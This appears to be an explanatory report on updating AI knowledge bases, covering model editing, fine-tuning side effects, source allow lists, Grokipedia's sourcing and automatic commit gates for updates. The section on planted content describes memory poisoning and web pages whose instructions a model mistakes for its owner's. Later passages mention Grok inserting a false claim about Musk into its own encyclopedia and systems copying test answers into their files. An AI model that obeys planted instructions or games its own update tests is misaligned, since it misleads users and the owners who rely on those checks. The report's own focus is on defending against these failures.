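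Editing can also damage a model's ability to use language. In a test of medical editing, *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that Llama models edited with MEMIT, a widely used method, produced strings of random punctuation. Models edited with the newer AlphaEdit kept most of their abilities after 100 edits. *ManiEdit* (2026), which presents a method for editing longer passages, reports that models edited with two rival methods scored almost zero on basic language tests after 100 edits, while models edited with its own method maintained their performance after 500.

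Liu and colleagues explain this by how fast the total change to the weights grows. MEMIT calculates each edit without regard to earlier ones, so in the worst case the total change grows in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit takes earlier edits into account, which slows the growth to roughly the logarithm of that number. In one comparison, both methods had failed by 2,000 edits. Liu and colleagues' own method gives the same result as making all the edits at once from the original weights, and it keeps the total change below a fixed limit. The table shows its results on Qwen3 8B in two standard tests.

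| | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 1,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact, original wording | 98.8% | 91.3% | 94.8% | 90.9% |
| New fact, rephrased | 54.4% | 49.0% | 89.1% | 84.5% |
| Unrelated facts | 11.3% | 8.8% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| General knowledge exam | 72.5% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 70.5% |

The method avoids collapse, but on CounterFact the model got about half the new facts wrong when the question was reworded. This matters for doctors, who won't all phrase a question the same way. The low scores for unrelated facts are also worrying, though the table doesn't include the unedited model's score for comparison. The tests check only whether the model ranks the new answer first, so the 91% here isn't comparable with Yang and colleagues' 38.5%.

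The best evidence on real changes to facts comes from Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. They collected 506,035 questions and answers from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024 and used them to update five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. MEMIT and two similar methods collapsed within a few hundred edits. Ordinary fine-tuning worked well for about 100,000 updates and then got worse. RAG did best, though it took up to twice as long to answer.

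That comparison favoured RAG somewhat, because its store contained the test questions and their answers. Its near-perfect score on the original wording therefore means little, but it also answered 78.6% of rephrased questions correctly. RAG did badly when a question required two of the new facts. The search found both only 10% of the time, and even when it did, the models often failed to combine them.

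### Whether the consequences follow

Suppose a hospital changes its first-choice antidepressant from citalopram to sertraline, and the assistant is fine-tuned on the change. The assistant might correctly name sertraline as the first choice, yet give citalopram's limit when a doctor asks for the maximum dose of the hospital's first-choice antidepressant.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured this kind of failure in three models. After fine-tuning, the models recalled the new fact 97% to 100% of the time, but correctly answered only about 30% of questions that required using it to reach another fact they knew. Even with their original knowledge, they answered only 51% to 54% of such questions correctly. Writing out their reasoning might have helped, but the test didn't allow it.

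Shi traces the failure to where the model stores the new fact. Fine-tuning mostly changes the late layers, which determine the words of the answer. To find the head of state of a person's new country, the model must represent that country in its middle layers, but those layers still represent the old one. Adding a training term that corrects the middle layers raised accuracy to between 62% and 71%.

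Other methods do worse on related tests. In *SUIT* (2025), three editing methods got 19% to 26% of the logical consequences of single edits right. *EtCon* (2025) reached 24% to 26% on questions that required reasoning from an edited fact, despite an added training stage meant to help models use their edits.

### Damage to similar facts

Shi also checked facts of the same type that the model had gotten right before the update, such as other people's countries. Ordinary fine-tuning left only 26% to 42% of them intact, and the improved method left 46% to 66%. Each test case started from a fresh copy of the model, so this damage didn't come from a long series of updates.

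Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that similar names are a main reason models hallucinate after fine-tuning on new facts. They taught models invented facts about places. When a place had a city-like name, such as "Bergadena", the models made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When it had a code like "Loc_fcfb42", the models forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Drug names may be particularly risky, since the closely related drugs citalopram and escitalopram have different dose limits.

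In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, a small Qwen model learned 8,000 new facts, and its accuracy on facts it already knew fell by about 15 points from its peak. Self-distillation, which penalises the model when its answers differ from those of a copy saved before it learned the new facts, cut the drop to about 2 points and had almost no effect on how well the model learned them. Mixing old material into the training also helps, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that text written by the model can be used in place of the original training data. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) warns that average accuracy can hide what a model has forgotten, as it can with condensed notes.

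### Weights compared with an external store

Even an accurate update is harder to manage in a model's weights than in a knowledge store. A partial remedy is to keep the original weights fixed and put the new knowledge in a small, separate set of numbers. The most common version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the original, so an owner can keep many LoRAs.

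| | External store | The model's own weights | Add-on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect an entry | Read it | Question the model in several wordings | Question the model with and without the add-on |
| Trace it to a source | Follow the entry's link, if it has one | Search the saved training data | Search that add-on's training data |
| Remove it alone | Delete it | No dependable general method | Only if the add-on holds nothing else |
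| Confine it to one user or task | Restrict who can search it | Not possible with one shared model | Load the add-on only for that user or task |

ALAS saves the web address and retrieval date for each training example. These records help an investigator find a bad source, but they can't show that a particular example caused a wrong answer, since the model may have learned the same thing in its original training.

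Direct edits may be easier to remove than fine-tuned facts. Liu and colleagues' solution uses sums with one term per edit, so in principle an owner could subtract the terms for a bad edit and recalculate from the original weights. The owner must have saved the keys and values for the edits, and the removal is exact only when changes to one layer don't alter the keys and values for the next.

### Restoring a checkpoint

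The simplest way to undo a bad fine-tuning run is to go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. But in ALAS each run starts from the model the previous run produced, so restoring an old checkpoint also discards everything the system learned afterwards. Suppose it learns 100 facts a week, and after ten weeks a pharmacist finds a false dose limit learned in week 3. Going back to the week 2 checkpoint removes the false limit and 799 other facts.

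To get those facts back, the owner has to correct the training data and repeat eight runs, at tens of dollars each for a large model. The repeated runs may not produce quite the same model, so the owner has to test it again. The owner could instead keep the current model and train it on the correct limit, but that update carries the same risk to similar facts.

If each week had its own add-on, trained independently on the original model, the owner could detach week 3 and lose only 99 good facts until a replacement was ready. But to use the add-ons together, the system must either choose which ones to load for each question, which brings back the search problem that storing facts in weights was supposed to avoid, or merge them. Thede and colleagues found that partly merging each new add-on into the accumulated one kept accuracy steadier over all 506,035 questions. After merging, though, the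 owner can no longer simply detach one week.

An add-on such as LoRA can also damage a model's existing knowledge while it is attached. Shi used LoRA for all the fine-tuning tests, including those in which the model lost most of the similar facts. Kaplan and colleagues tried several sizes of LoRA, and none protected existing knowledge nearly as well as self-distillation.

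## Limits on which sources may change the knowledge base

A dose limit stored in a system's wiki or weights can only be as reliable as the page it came from, and models are poor at judging whether pages are reliable. When Hu and colleagues added invented and redated claims to the pages in their test, GPT-5.4 mini stopped giving correct answers to about four in ten of the questions it had still been getting right. The chatbots in NPR's test were harder to fool, but about a quarter of the time they still failed to debunk a false story.

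The misleading pages in Hu and colleagues' test had no web addresses, so the model could judge a claim only by its text. A source constraint adds a check on who published the page. It is simple to enforce because an ordinary program can compare the page's web address with a list before any language model reads the page.

### Closed collections and allowed sites

The strictest limit is to allow updates only from a closed collection of sources. For example, a hospital can buy a licence for a medicines guide and let its assistant write entries only from that guide. Blogs, news reports and deliberately planted pages can't enter the knowledge base because the system never fetches them.

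The entries can then be no fresher than the guide. If a new edition comes out every six months and a drug's label changes twice a year on average, an entry is current only 63% of the time, according to Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula. The assistant also learns nothing about drugs the guide leaves out, and it can still misread a correct page.

An allow list is a looser limit that lets the assistant search the live web but write entries only from named sites, such as the FDA's and those of a few medical journals. The assistant can pick up a new dose limit on the day the FDA announces it, and a blog that repeats the old limit has no effect on the knowledge base.

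Allow lists usually name whole sites, which can hold very different kinds of material. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025), in *Epistemic Substitution*, sorted nearly 600,000 encyclopedia citations by the type of work cited. More than half of the cited YouTube videos were user-generated, and most of the others came from companies or news organisations. Of 584 citations to the opinion sections of six major news sites, 89% counted as opinion or advocacy. An allow list that included those sites for their reporting would also admit their opinion pieces, unless it named the permitted sections.

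Nor does a good address show that the system read the page, as Luna's outdated answer about PayPal's chief executive showed.

### Blocked sites and Wikipedia's ratings

A block list lets a system use any site that isn't on it. ALAS, which retrains a model on web research, works this way. A block list keeps out known bad sites without limiting coverage much, but it doesn't protect against a bad site that nobody has reported yet.

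The best-known public ratings of this kind come from Wikipedia, where volunteer editors keep a list of sources whose reliability they have often debated. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) describes the list's categories, which range from "generally reliable" through "no consensus" to "generally unreliable", "deprecated" and "blacklisted". The list covers only 880 sites, and editors don't enforce it strictly. About 22% of the Wikipedia articles in the study cited at least one generally unreliable source, and 0.6% cited a blacklisted one.

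Most sources have no rating. In the study, sources rated reliable, unreliable or blacklisted together account for about 16% of Wikipedia's citations. A system that blocked every unreliable or blacklisted site would still need a rule for the unrated majority. If it accepted every unrated source, the list would make little difference on obscure subjects.

### Grokipedia

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. It opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, many of them adapted from Wikipedia, whose licence allows this. xAI's language model, Grok, chooses the sources and writes and revises the text. Readers can't edit articles, but they can suggest changes, which Grok approves or rejects.

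DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that in the first few months, the typical suggested edit to Grokipedia got a decision in about three minutes. By February 2026, more than three quarters of suggestions came from Grok itself, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Grok accepted two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

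Triedman and Mantzarlis, both at Cornell Tech, collected nearly every Grokipedia article in the days after the launch and compared them with the Wikipedia articles of the same title. Of the Grokipedia articles, 56% carried a notice that their text came from Wikipedia. The rest are a better test of how Grok chooses sources. Of these, 11.7% cited at least one blacklisted site, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. These Grokipedia articles were also 3.2 times as likely as the matching Wikipedia articles to cite a generally unreliable source.

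These ratios count articles with at least one bad citation, so they depend partly on length. Grokipedia's articles are much longer and cite about twice as many sources, which gives each article more chances to include a bad one. Measuring bad citations as a share of all citations avoids this problem.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to generally reliable sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
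| Citations to generally unreliable sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Across the whole site, Grokipedia's articles were nine times as likely as Wikipedia's to cite a blacklisted source. The share of its citations that went to such sources was just under four times Wikipedia's before rounding. Article length therefore explains much of the larger ratio, but Grok also cited worse sources by this standard.

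Wikipedia was bound to come out ahead in this comparison because the standard was its own list of sources, which its editors try to avoid. Musk also founded Grokipedia because he thinks Wikipedia is biased. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with outside scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine several expert ratings of news sites. Sites scoring at least 0.6 received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Sites scoring 0.2 or less had three times as large a share on Grokipedia, but still made up only 0.03% of its citations. These included the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, which Grokipedia cited 42 times, and the conspiracy site InfoWars, which it cited 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

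The outside scores address much of the objection, but they leave most citations unrated, and the experts behind them may share the outlook of Wikipedia's editors. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the organisation that runs Wikipedia, though the study was independent of it.

The worst sourcing was on contested subjects. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* reports that most entries follow Wikipedia closely, while the heavily rewritten ones often cover sensitive topics. In the Cornell Tech data, 93% of articles on controversial topics had no Wikipedia notice, compared with 44% of all articles. More than a fifth of the controversial articles cited a blacklisted source.

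### Errors that a source list would miss

Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger traced several of Grokipedia's inaccuracies to bad sources (Sanger, in *Grokipedia*), and added that it lacks the judgement to question a source that conflicts with others. But restricting Grokipedia to good sources would still have left many errors in place.

In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist Adair (2026) describes a Grokipedia article that combined his career with that of a baseball player of the same name, who died in 2002. Every source for such an article could be accurate about the man it describes. Adair also counted 32 errors in the 5,600-word article that was actually about him, and only seven seemed to be pure inventions.

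Invented sources are a separate problem. The reporter Charlie Savage found that his Grokipedia entry relied on articles that don't exist and described events that never happened. Savage (2026) recounts in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* that most of the false claims were corrected after a reader proposed an experiment. A model that can write its own citations can attribute an invented article to a newspaper on the allow list, so the list works only if a program fetches the page and records the address itself.

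### What Grokipedia has changed since

Grokipedia now has more than 6 million articles, and Grok seems to have rewritten much of the site on 14 March 2026. Mehdizadeh and colleagues collected new data that September for 1,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and their Grokipedia counterparts. User-generated material, such as social media posts and personal blogs, made up 4.9 times as large a share of citations on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The share of academic sources was 2.7 times as large on Wikipedia as on Grokipedia. This gap was smaller in science and technology articles, where academic sources made up 35% of citations on Wikipedia and 25% on Grokipedia.

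Triedman and Mantzarlis had found that, at launch, 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains were academic sites, compared with 2 of Wikipedia's. The difference probably comes mostly from the method, because Wikipedia often cites scholarly books through Google Books or the Internet Archive, and Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified those citations by the book instead of the website. Their categories describe a source's type, not its reliability, so the new data can't show whether Grok now cites fewer blacklisted sites.

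Grokipedia has also become somewhat more open about its edits. In November 2025 PolitiFact noted that readers could not see which changes Grok had made. Articles now list suggested edits and the decisions on them, but DiResta and Robertson found that many edits once marked accepted are now marked rejected, including some whose text seems to be in the article.

Grokipedia's loose sourcing didn't keep it current either. DiResta and Robertson found no sign that any article had changed between 24 April and early August 2026. Readers had suggested adding SpaceX's stock market launch of 12 June, one of the most widely reported events of the summer, but the suggestion was still waiting for review. In all, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. Updates resumed in late September, Silverman (2026) reported in *Briefing* under the headline "Grokipedia is back (kinda)".

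### Weighting sources by reliability

A list divides sites into good and bad, but an owner may want finer distinctions. A system can give each source a weight and add up the weights for and against a claim. If a source is right with probability *a*, its errors are independent of the others', and the claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand, the best weight is

*w* = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*))

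A regulator that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and a blog that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. The regulator outweighs three blogs that contradict it (2.54 together) but not four (3.39). That would be a poor rule for the citalopram limit, because the FDA sets the limit and no number of blogs should be able to overrule the agency. Weights are better suited to questions that no source has the authority to settle.

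The simplest way to estimate *a* is to check a source against vetted material. If a pharmacist checks 100 of the source's statements and finds 95 correct, the estimate is accurate to within about four percentage points. The estimate applies only to the subjects in the sample, since a site that is reliable on football may make more mistakes about drugs.

It is also possible to estimate reliability with no answer key at all, using only how often the sources agree. Suppose three sources each judge a long series of statements true or false, each is as accurate on true statements as on false ones, and their errors are independent. Sources *i* and *j* agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

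*A*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ + (1 − *a*ᵢ)(1 − *a*ⱼ)

Now let *b* = 2*a* − 1, which is 0 for a source that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The equation becomes 2*A*ᵢⱼ − 1 = *b*ᵢ*b*ⱼ. Three sources form three pairs, which is enough to solve for each source:

*b*₁² = (2*A*₁₂ − 1)(2*A*₁₃ − 1) / (2*A*₂₃ − 1)

Suppose a regulator and a textbook agree 86% of the time, the regulator and a blog 68%, and the textbook and the blog 66%. Then *b*₁² is 0.72 × 0.36 / 0.32 = 0.81, so *b*₁ is 0.9 and the regulator is right 95% of the time. The same method gives 90% for the textbook and 70% for the blog. The only other requirement is that the sources do better than guessing, because three sources that were usually wrong would produce the same rates of agreement.

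The method fails when one source copies another. If a second blog that copies the first replaces the textbook, the two blogs always agree with each other, and each agrees with the regulator 68% of the time. The formula then rates both blogs as perfect and the regulator at 68%. A system that set its weights this way would favor the blogs whenever they disagreed with the regulator. Scoring even one of the sources against vetted material would expose the mistake.

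### Requiring independent agreement

An owner who can't rate sources may instead require several of them to agree before the system stores a claim. If three independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time, all three are wrong 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the other two always copy the first, all three are wrong 10% of the time, as often as one source alone. Even if they copy it for only one claim in ten, all three are wrong 1.09% of the time, about eleven times as often as with full independence.

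Requiring three independent sources to agree on a claim would also keep out more than a quarter of true claims, because at these error rates all three are correct only 73% of the time.

Counting the websites that agree is not enough, because some may have copied others, and copying can be hard to see. A shared mistake is one of the few dependable signs. Two writers who both give the right date may have worked separately, but they're unlikely to make the same odd error by chance. For example, the Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles on an Indian power station both include the words "Commissioned on 1996", though Grokipedia's version had no notice that the text came from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations pointed to Wikipedia or its sister sites, so a program that checked only citations would have missed nearly all of the copying.

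Other AI systems now draw on Grokipedia in turn. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations to it, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. A program that checked a claim against Wikipedia, Grokipedia and ChatGPT could easily count one source three times.

Grokipedia also cites Grok. At launch it had 1,050 links to users' conversations with the chatbot on X. Its article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt supported one sentence with a conversation in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt". Grok said at the end of its answer that some of the material was speculative, but the article cited the conversation like any other source.

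Requiring independent sources to agree doesn't help when a single source determines the fact. The FDA decides what the citalopram label says, so every other page that gives the dose limit is copying the label, directly or indirectly. Waiting for three sources would delay the update without making it more reliable. Agreement is more useful for claims that people can observe separately, such as whether a plane landed in Iran.

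### Guarantees when only a few sources are bad

Reliability weights assume that errors happen by chance, which isn't true of sources that set out to deceive. Another group of methods assumes only that the number of bad sources is limited. If at most *f* of *n* sources are bad and all the others give the right answer, a majority vote is right whenever *n* is at least 2*f* + 1, however the bad sources coordinate. With five sources, for example, the vote is right even if two are bad.

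For numbers, the median gives similar protection. If three honest sources put a dose at 40 mg and two bad ones put it at 400 mg, the median is 40 mg and the average is 184 mg.

In voting with a language model, the model answers from each page separately, and an ordinary program counts the answers. The system keeps the pages separate because a bad page in a shared prompt could affect how the model reads the others. Suppose the model reads ten pages and answers 40 mg for eight of them and 60 mg for two. Even if two of the eight pages were bad, and honest pages in their place would have led to 60 mg, 40 mg would still have won six to four. With three bad pages, the vote could have tied, so the result is safe against at most two bad pages.

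This approach uses one model call per page and can't combine facts from different pages, so it would fail on a question like the earlier one about revenue growth.

Honest sources also make mistakes. If each is independently wrong 10% of the time, then five sources, two of them bad, give the right answer only 73% of the time in the worst case, because all three honest ones have to be right. With eleven sources, two of them bad, the figure is 99%.

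The owner cannot calculate *f*, the maximum number of bad sources. One person can run many websites, so it is hard to trust an assumption that at most two sources are bad on the open web. The assumption is more believable for a list of eleven publishers that somebody has checked.

The guarantee also does not protect against stale pages. On the morning of the FDA's announcement, perhaps one page in ten gave the new citalopram limit. The other nine were out of date but not malicious, and a vote would have kept the assistant giving the old limit of 60 mg until most of them had changed.

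### Planted content

NewsGuard's audits found that some people publish false material so that AI systems will repeat it. A system that stores what it retrieves is a more valuable target than one that only searches, because one stored falsehood can affect many later answers. Security researchers use the term "memory poisoning" for planted content that ends up in an agent's stored notes.

A planted page may contain instructions as well as false claims. Language models receive their instructions and their reading material as one stretch of text, so they can mistake a sentence in a web page for an instruction from their owner. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*, and warn that an agent's lasting memory and repeated use of tools can turn a small breach into a much larger failure.

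For this reason, the part of a system that reads the web should not be able to write to its store. In the medicines assistant, one component could read any page but would have no access to the wiki. It would pass on a short claim, with the passage and address it came from. A separate program would check the address against the allow list, and only claims from listed sites could become proposed entries. This fits the quarantine that Ding and colleagues recommend for new records. The design doesn't stop false claims from listed sites, but it prevents a planted page elsewhere on the web from changing the wiki directly.

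Distinguishing between the sources an assistant may read and those it may use to update entries also eases the conflict between freshness and reliability. The assistant can read widely to notice that something may have changed, then look for confirmation in a source approved for updates. A blog post about a new citalopram dose limit would be a good reason to check the FDA's website, but not to change the entry.

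Grok's suggestions for Grokipedia seem to come from trending topics and daily news on X, according to CJR. On 31 January 2026, a day after the release of a batch of files on Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him. That batch mentioned him several times. Trending posts may have justified looking into the matter, but the claim needed checking against the files.

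### What strict lists cost

A strict list makes the system wait until a listed source covers the change. The break-even model for human review applies here too, with *d* as the extra wait, *q* as the share of updates from all sources that are false, and *r* as the same share for listed sources. If *q* is 10% and *r* is 2%, the list gives fewer wrong entries as long as the wait is under about 16 days for a fact that changes twice a year, or 14 hours for one that changes weekly. A medical journal that takes months to publish would be too slow for either. Drug labels avoid this wait because the FDA's own site is on the list and is the first to publish changes.

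Strict source lists can also exclude useful information. Adair found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him, but it dwelt on trivial events, gave too little attention to more important ones, and included no criticism of his work. Grokipedia's article added details from obscure websites, and Adair thinks Wikipedia's editors could use AI to find such material. Editors would still need to check it, since Grokipedia's article contained 32 errors.

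On political subjects, a list also reflects the outlook of the people who wrote it. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles. Where the two encyclopedias differed most, the news outlets Grokipedia often cited were further to the right, mainly in articles on history, religion, literature and art. Someone who thinks Wikipedia leans left could see this as a correction. The ratings can't settle that dispute, because people also disagree about whether the ratings are fair. An owner could keep a strict list for dates, doses and other checkable facts, and allow a wider range of sources for opinions, as long as each entry names whose opinion it is.

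Listed sources are also sometimes wrong. Both news outlets that published the false story about a Chinese cargo plane would be on many allow lists. A strict list can make the error harder to correct, because the tracking company and the airline that denied the story would probably not be on it. The owner could let unlisted sources challenge an entry but not rewrite it. A denial from the airline would then mark the story as disputed until somebody checked it.

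## Automatic tests before an update is accepted

The medicines assistant can misread even the best source on its list, for example by taking 60 mg from the FDA's table of heart measurements. A commit gate can catch the mistake before a doctor relies on it. The system places the proposed entry in a temporary copy of the knowledge base, which ordinary searches don't reach. Software tests the entry there and adds it to the live knowledge base only if it passes.

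Most systems don't test an update before accepting it. Ding and colleagues counted 87 works on agent memory that deal with validation, but most only filter entries at retrieval. Commercial programming assistants also differ in how they check memory, according to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026). GitHub Copilot checks a stored fact about a codebase just before using it. Gemini CLI applies automatically extracted memory only after someone approves it, while Claude Code writes memory that the user can inspect and edit.

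The simplest tests check an entry's form. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) describes a system that accepts an update only if it has the required format, stays within the type of task it came from, is based on recorded evidence and doesn't override fixed rules. The system also merges near-duplicates. Tests like these could reject a dose limit that names no patient group, but they would accept "maximum for all adults: 60 mg" with a link to the FDA's notice, because the entry's form is correct.

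Other tests check either whether an update improves the system's performance or whether a statement is true. An update can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

### Why a higher score isn't enough

A common way to test whether an update is useful is to try it on a small set of questions with known answers and keep it if the score rises. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) calls this greedy acceptance and shows that it goes wrong when a system repeats it many times on the same questions.

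Suppose the test has 40 questions, and a useless change to the system's instructions affects eight of its answers. Each of the eight is equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The score stays the same if the eight split evenly, which happens 27% of the time. Otherwise it is as likely to rise as to fall, so a system that accepts any change that raises its score will accept a useless one about 36% of the time. If it tries 100 useless changes, its score on the 40 questions may keep rising without the system getting better at anything else.

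Scores can also move when nothing has changed, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), two runs with an identical memory differed by as much as 12 points on sets of 10 to 14 tasks. Noise of that size can make a gate reject good updates. In one trial without the gate, two of three updates lowered the score, by 10.4 and 6.2 points, so the gate would have rejected them. But on a separate set of tasks, all three resulting versions of the memory scored at least 14.5 points above the original.

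### How PACE decides

PACE runs the old and new versions of a system on the same questions. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for each question that only the new version gets right and by 0.5 for each question that only the old version gets right, and ignores the rest. It accepts the change as soon as the score reaches 20 and rejects it if the questions run out first.

Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. With one loss, the new version needs ten wins (0.5 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 28.8).

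The threshold of 20 limits the risk of accepting a useless change to 5%. If the new version is no better, a loss is at least as likely as a win, so on average a question multiplies the stake by at most (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1. The average stake therefore never rises above its starting value of 1. If more than one useless change in 20 reached a stake of 20, the average would exceed 1. The limit holds even though the program checks the stake after every question and stops as soon as it reaches 20. An ordinary significance test would lose its guarantee under such repeated checks.

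However, PACE misses many small improvements. With these multipliers, the stake tends to shrink unless the new version wins about 63% of the questions on which the two versions differ. PACE will therefore usually reject a change that wins 60% of them, even though it is a real improvement.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) that revised their own instructions for solving school mathematics problems. In the controlled test, the instructions started with one deliberately harmful line, so removing it was a known improvement. The gate used the same 40 questions throughout each run. ZayxShawn then used 120 separate questions to identify false changes, which the gate had accepted although they did not raise accuracy. The table gives averages over five runs.

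| Model | Rule | Changes accepted per run | Share that were false | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| 1.5 billion parameters | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
| 3 billion parameters | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
| 3 billion parameters | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |

PACE accepted the real improvement in every run and nothing else. For the smaller model, the greedy rule did just as well on accuracy, because the one big improvement outweighed the useless changes. For the larger model, the greedy rule was erratic, and with only five runs, the 20-point gap could be due to chance. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of questions matched PACE's results in the table. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore seems to come from comparing the versions question by question and requiring strong evidence, rather than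 from the betting scheme. PACE needed about 18% fewer test questions than the greedy rule, because it could stop early.

In a milder version, where the planted line lowered the model's score by about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 points and the greedy rule recovered all 18. However, 17% of the changes the greedy rule accepted were harmful.

The second test had no planted improvement and let the models' answers vary at random, as they do in normal use. The greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run, though some of those changes were false for two of the three models.

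### What PACE's guarantee leaves out

The 5% limit applies to each proposed change separately, so a system that tries 1,000 useless changes may still accept up to 50 of them. Raising the threshold from 20 to 1,000 would reduce that to about one, but a change would then need 18 straight wins. The proof also doesn't account for a system using results from earlier tests on the same questions to decide which changes to propose next.

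A system may also propose an update that contains the answers to the test questions. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) uses a separate model to reject updates that copy failed test questions and their correct answers into the system's files. In a knowledge base, such copying is hard to distinguish from a legitimate update, because a knowledge base is meant to store answers to questions. The owner can avoid the problem by keeping the test questions where the updating system can't read them.

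Updates that pass a test separately can still do harm together. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026), a model changed its own weights while it read. An automatic test, or gate, checked 113 changes against the same starting version and accepted all of them, but adding them all at once made the model much worse. Testing each change on top of those already accepted avoided this damage and kept about 56% of the benefit of ungated updating. The same problem could occur in a wiki if one update moved the dose exceptions for older patients from the drug pages to a separate page, and another deleted that page as a duplicate.

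PACE has a more basic problem with single facts. A correct change to the citalopram limit might affect only two or three answers in a general test of 40 questions, too few to get eight wins. Someone could write a dozen questions about citalopram, but they would already need to know the new limit to mark the answers. PACE is better suited to changes that affect many answers, such as new instructions for reading drug labels.

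### Looking for cases where a lesson fails

PACE compares versions on a general set of questions. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) write new tests for each proposed update, including some meant to make it fail. They began with agents that stored a lesson after each task. The lessons often helped on similar tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar, and broadly worded lessons did the most harm. Keeping only the lessons that would have helped with the original task didn't prevent errors from accumulating. This is a reason for caution about simpler tests such as the one in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026), which checks a memory by replaying the decision it came from.

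Their method, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution, requires every lesson to have four parts. In a flight-booking example, they are as follows:

- The precondition is that the task asks for a round trip with a stated origin, destination and dates.
- The behaviour is to select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching.
- The expected effect is a search that contains both dates and the right trip type.
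- The verifier is a program that checks the resulting state of the booking database.

The system applies the lesson temporarily and runs the agent with and without it on three sets of test tasks, or probes. Eight probes are new tasks where the lesson should help. Sixteen are falsification probes, which include tasks just inside or outside the lesson's precondition and decoys that look similar but require different behaviour. The last sixteen are tasks the agent could already do.

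Suppose the medicines assistant proposed the lesson "for an adult taking citalopram, give 40 mg as the maximum". A helpful probe would be about a healthy 35-year-old. Falsification probes could be about a 72-year-old, whose limit is 20 mg, or about the similarly named escitalopram. The remaining probes would repeat questions about other drugs that the assistant had already answered correctly.

The system stores the lesson permanently only if it meets all three of these conditions:

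- average gain on the helpful probes ≥ 3 points
- failure rate on the falsification probes ≤ 5%
- average loss on the tasks it could already do ≤ 1 point

If the lesson helps but fails in cases that a narrower precondition would exclude, the system narrows the precondition once and tests the lesson again. Otherwise, it rejects the lesson. After narrowing, the citalopram lesson might apply only to adults aged 60 or younger without liver impairment.

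These limits are stricter on harm than on benefit. When each task is scored right or wrong, one failure in 16 is 6.25%, so a single failed falsification probe blocks the lesson, as does a single task the agent can no longer do. But one extra success among the eight helpful probes is a gain of 12.5 points, well above the minimum.

Even so, a lesson that fails in 10% of such cases has a 19% chance of passing all 16 probes (0.9¹⁶). Showing with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 5% would take 59 probes without a failure. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter gate that allows for this uncertainty, but their main experiments used the plain failure rate.

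### How well the probes worked

In the tests by Tang and colleagues, 3.6% of the lessons that the full system stored were harmful, meaning they made the agent worse on separate tasks. Without falsification probes, 10.6% were harmful. In one run, the system accepted 104 of 380 proposed lessons. Another 101 passed the test for usefulness but failed a test for harm, so a gate that tested only for improvement would have stored them. On average, these 101 lessons failed 22.8% of their falsification probes, compared with 1.3% for the accepted lessons.

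In a separate breakdown by subject, the harmful-update rate was 1.9% for school mathematics and 13.1% for memory of long conversations. Tang and colleagues think the risk is lower in mathematics because answers are easy to mark exactly. The conversation figure is probably the better guide for a knowledge base.

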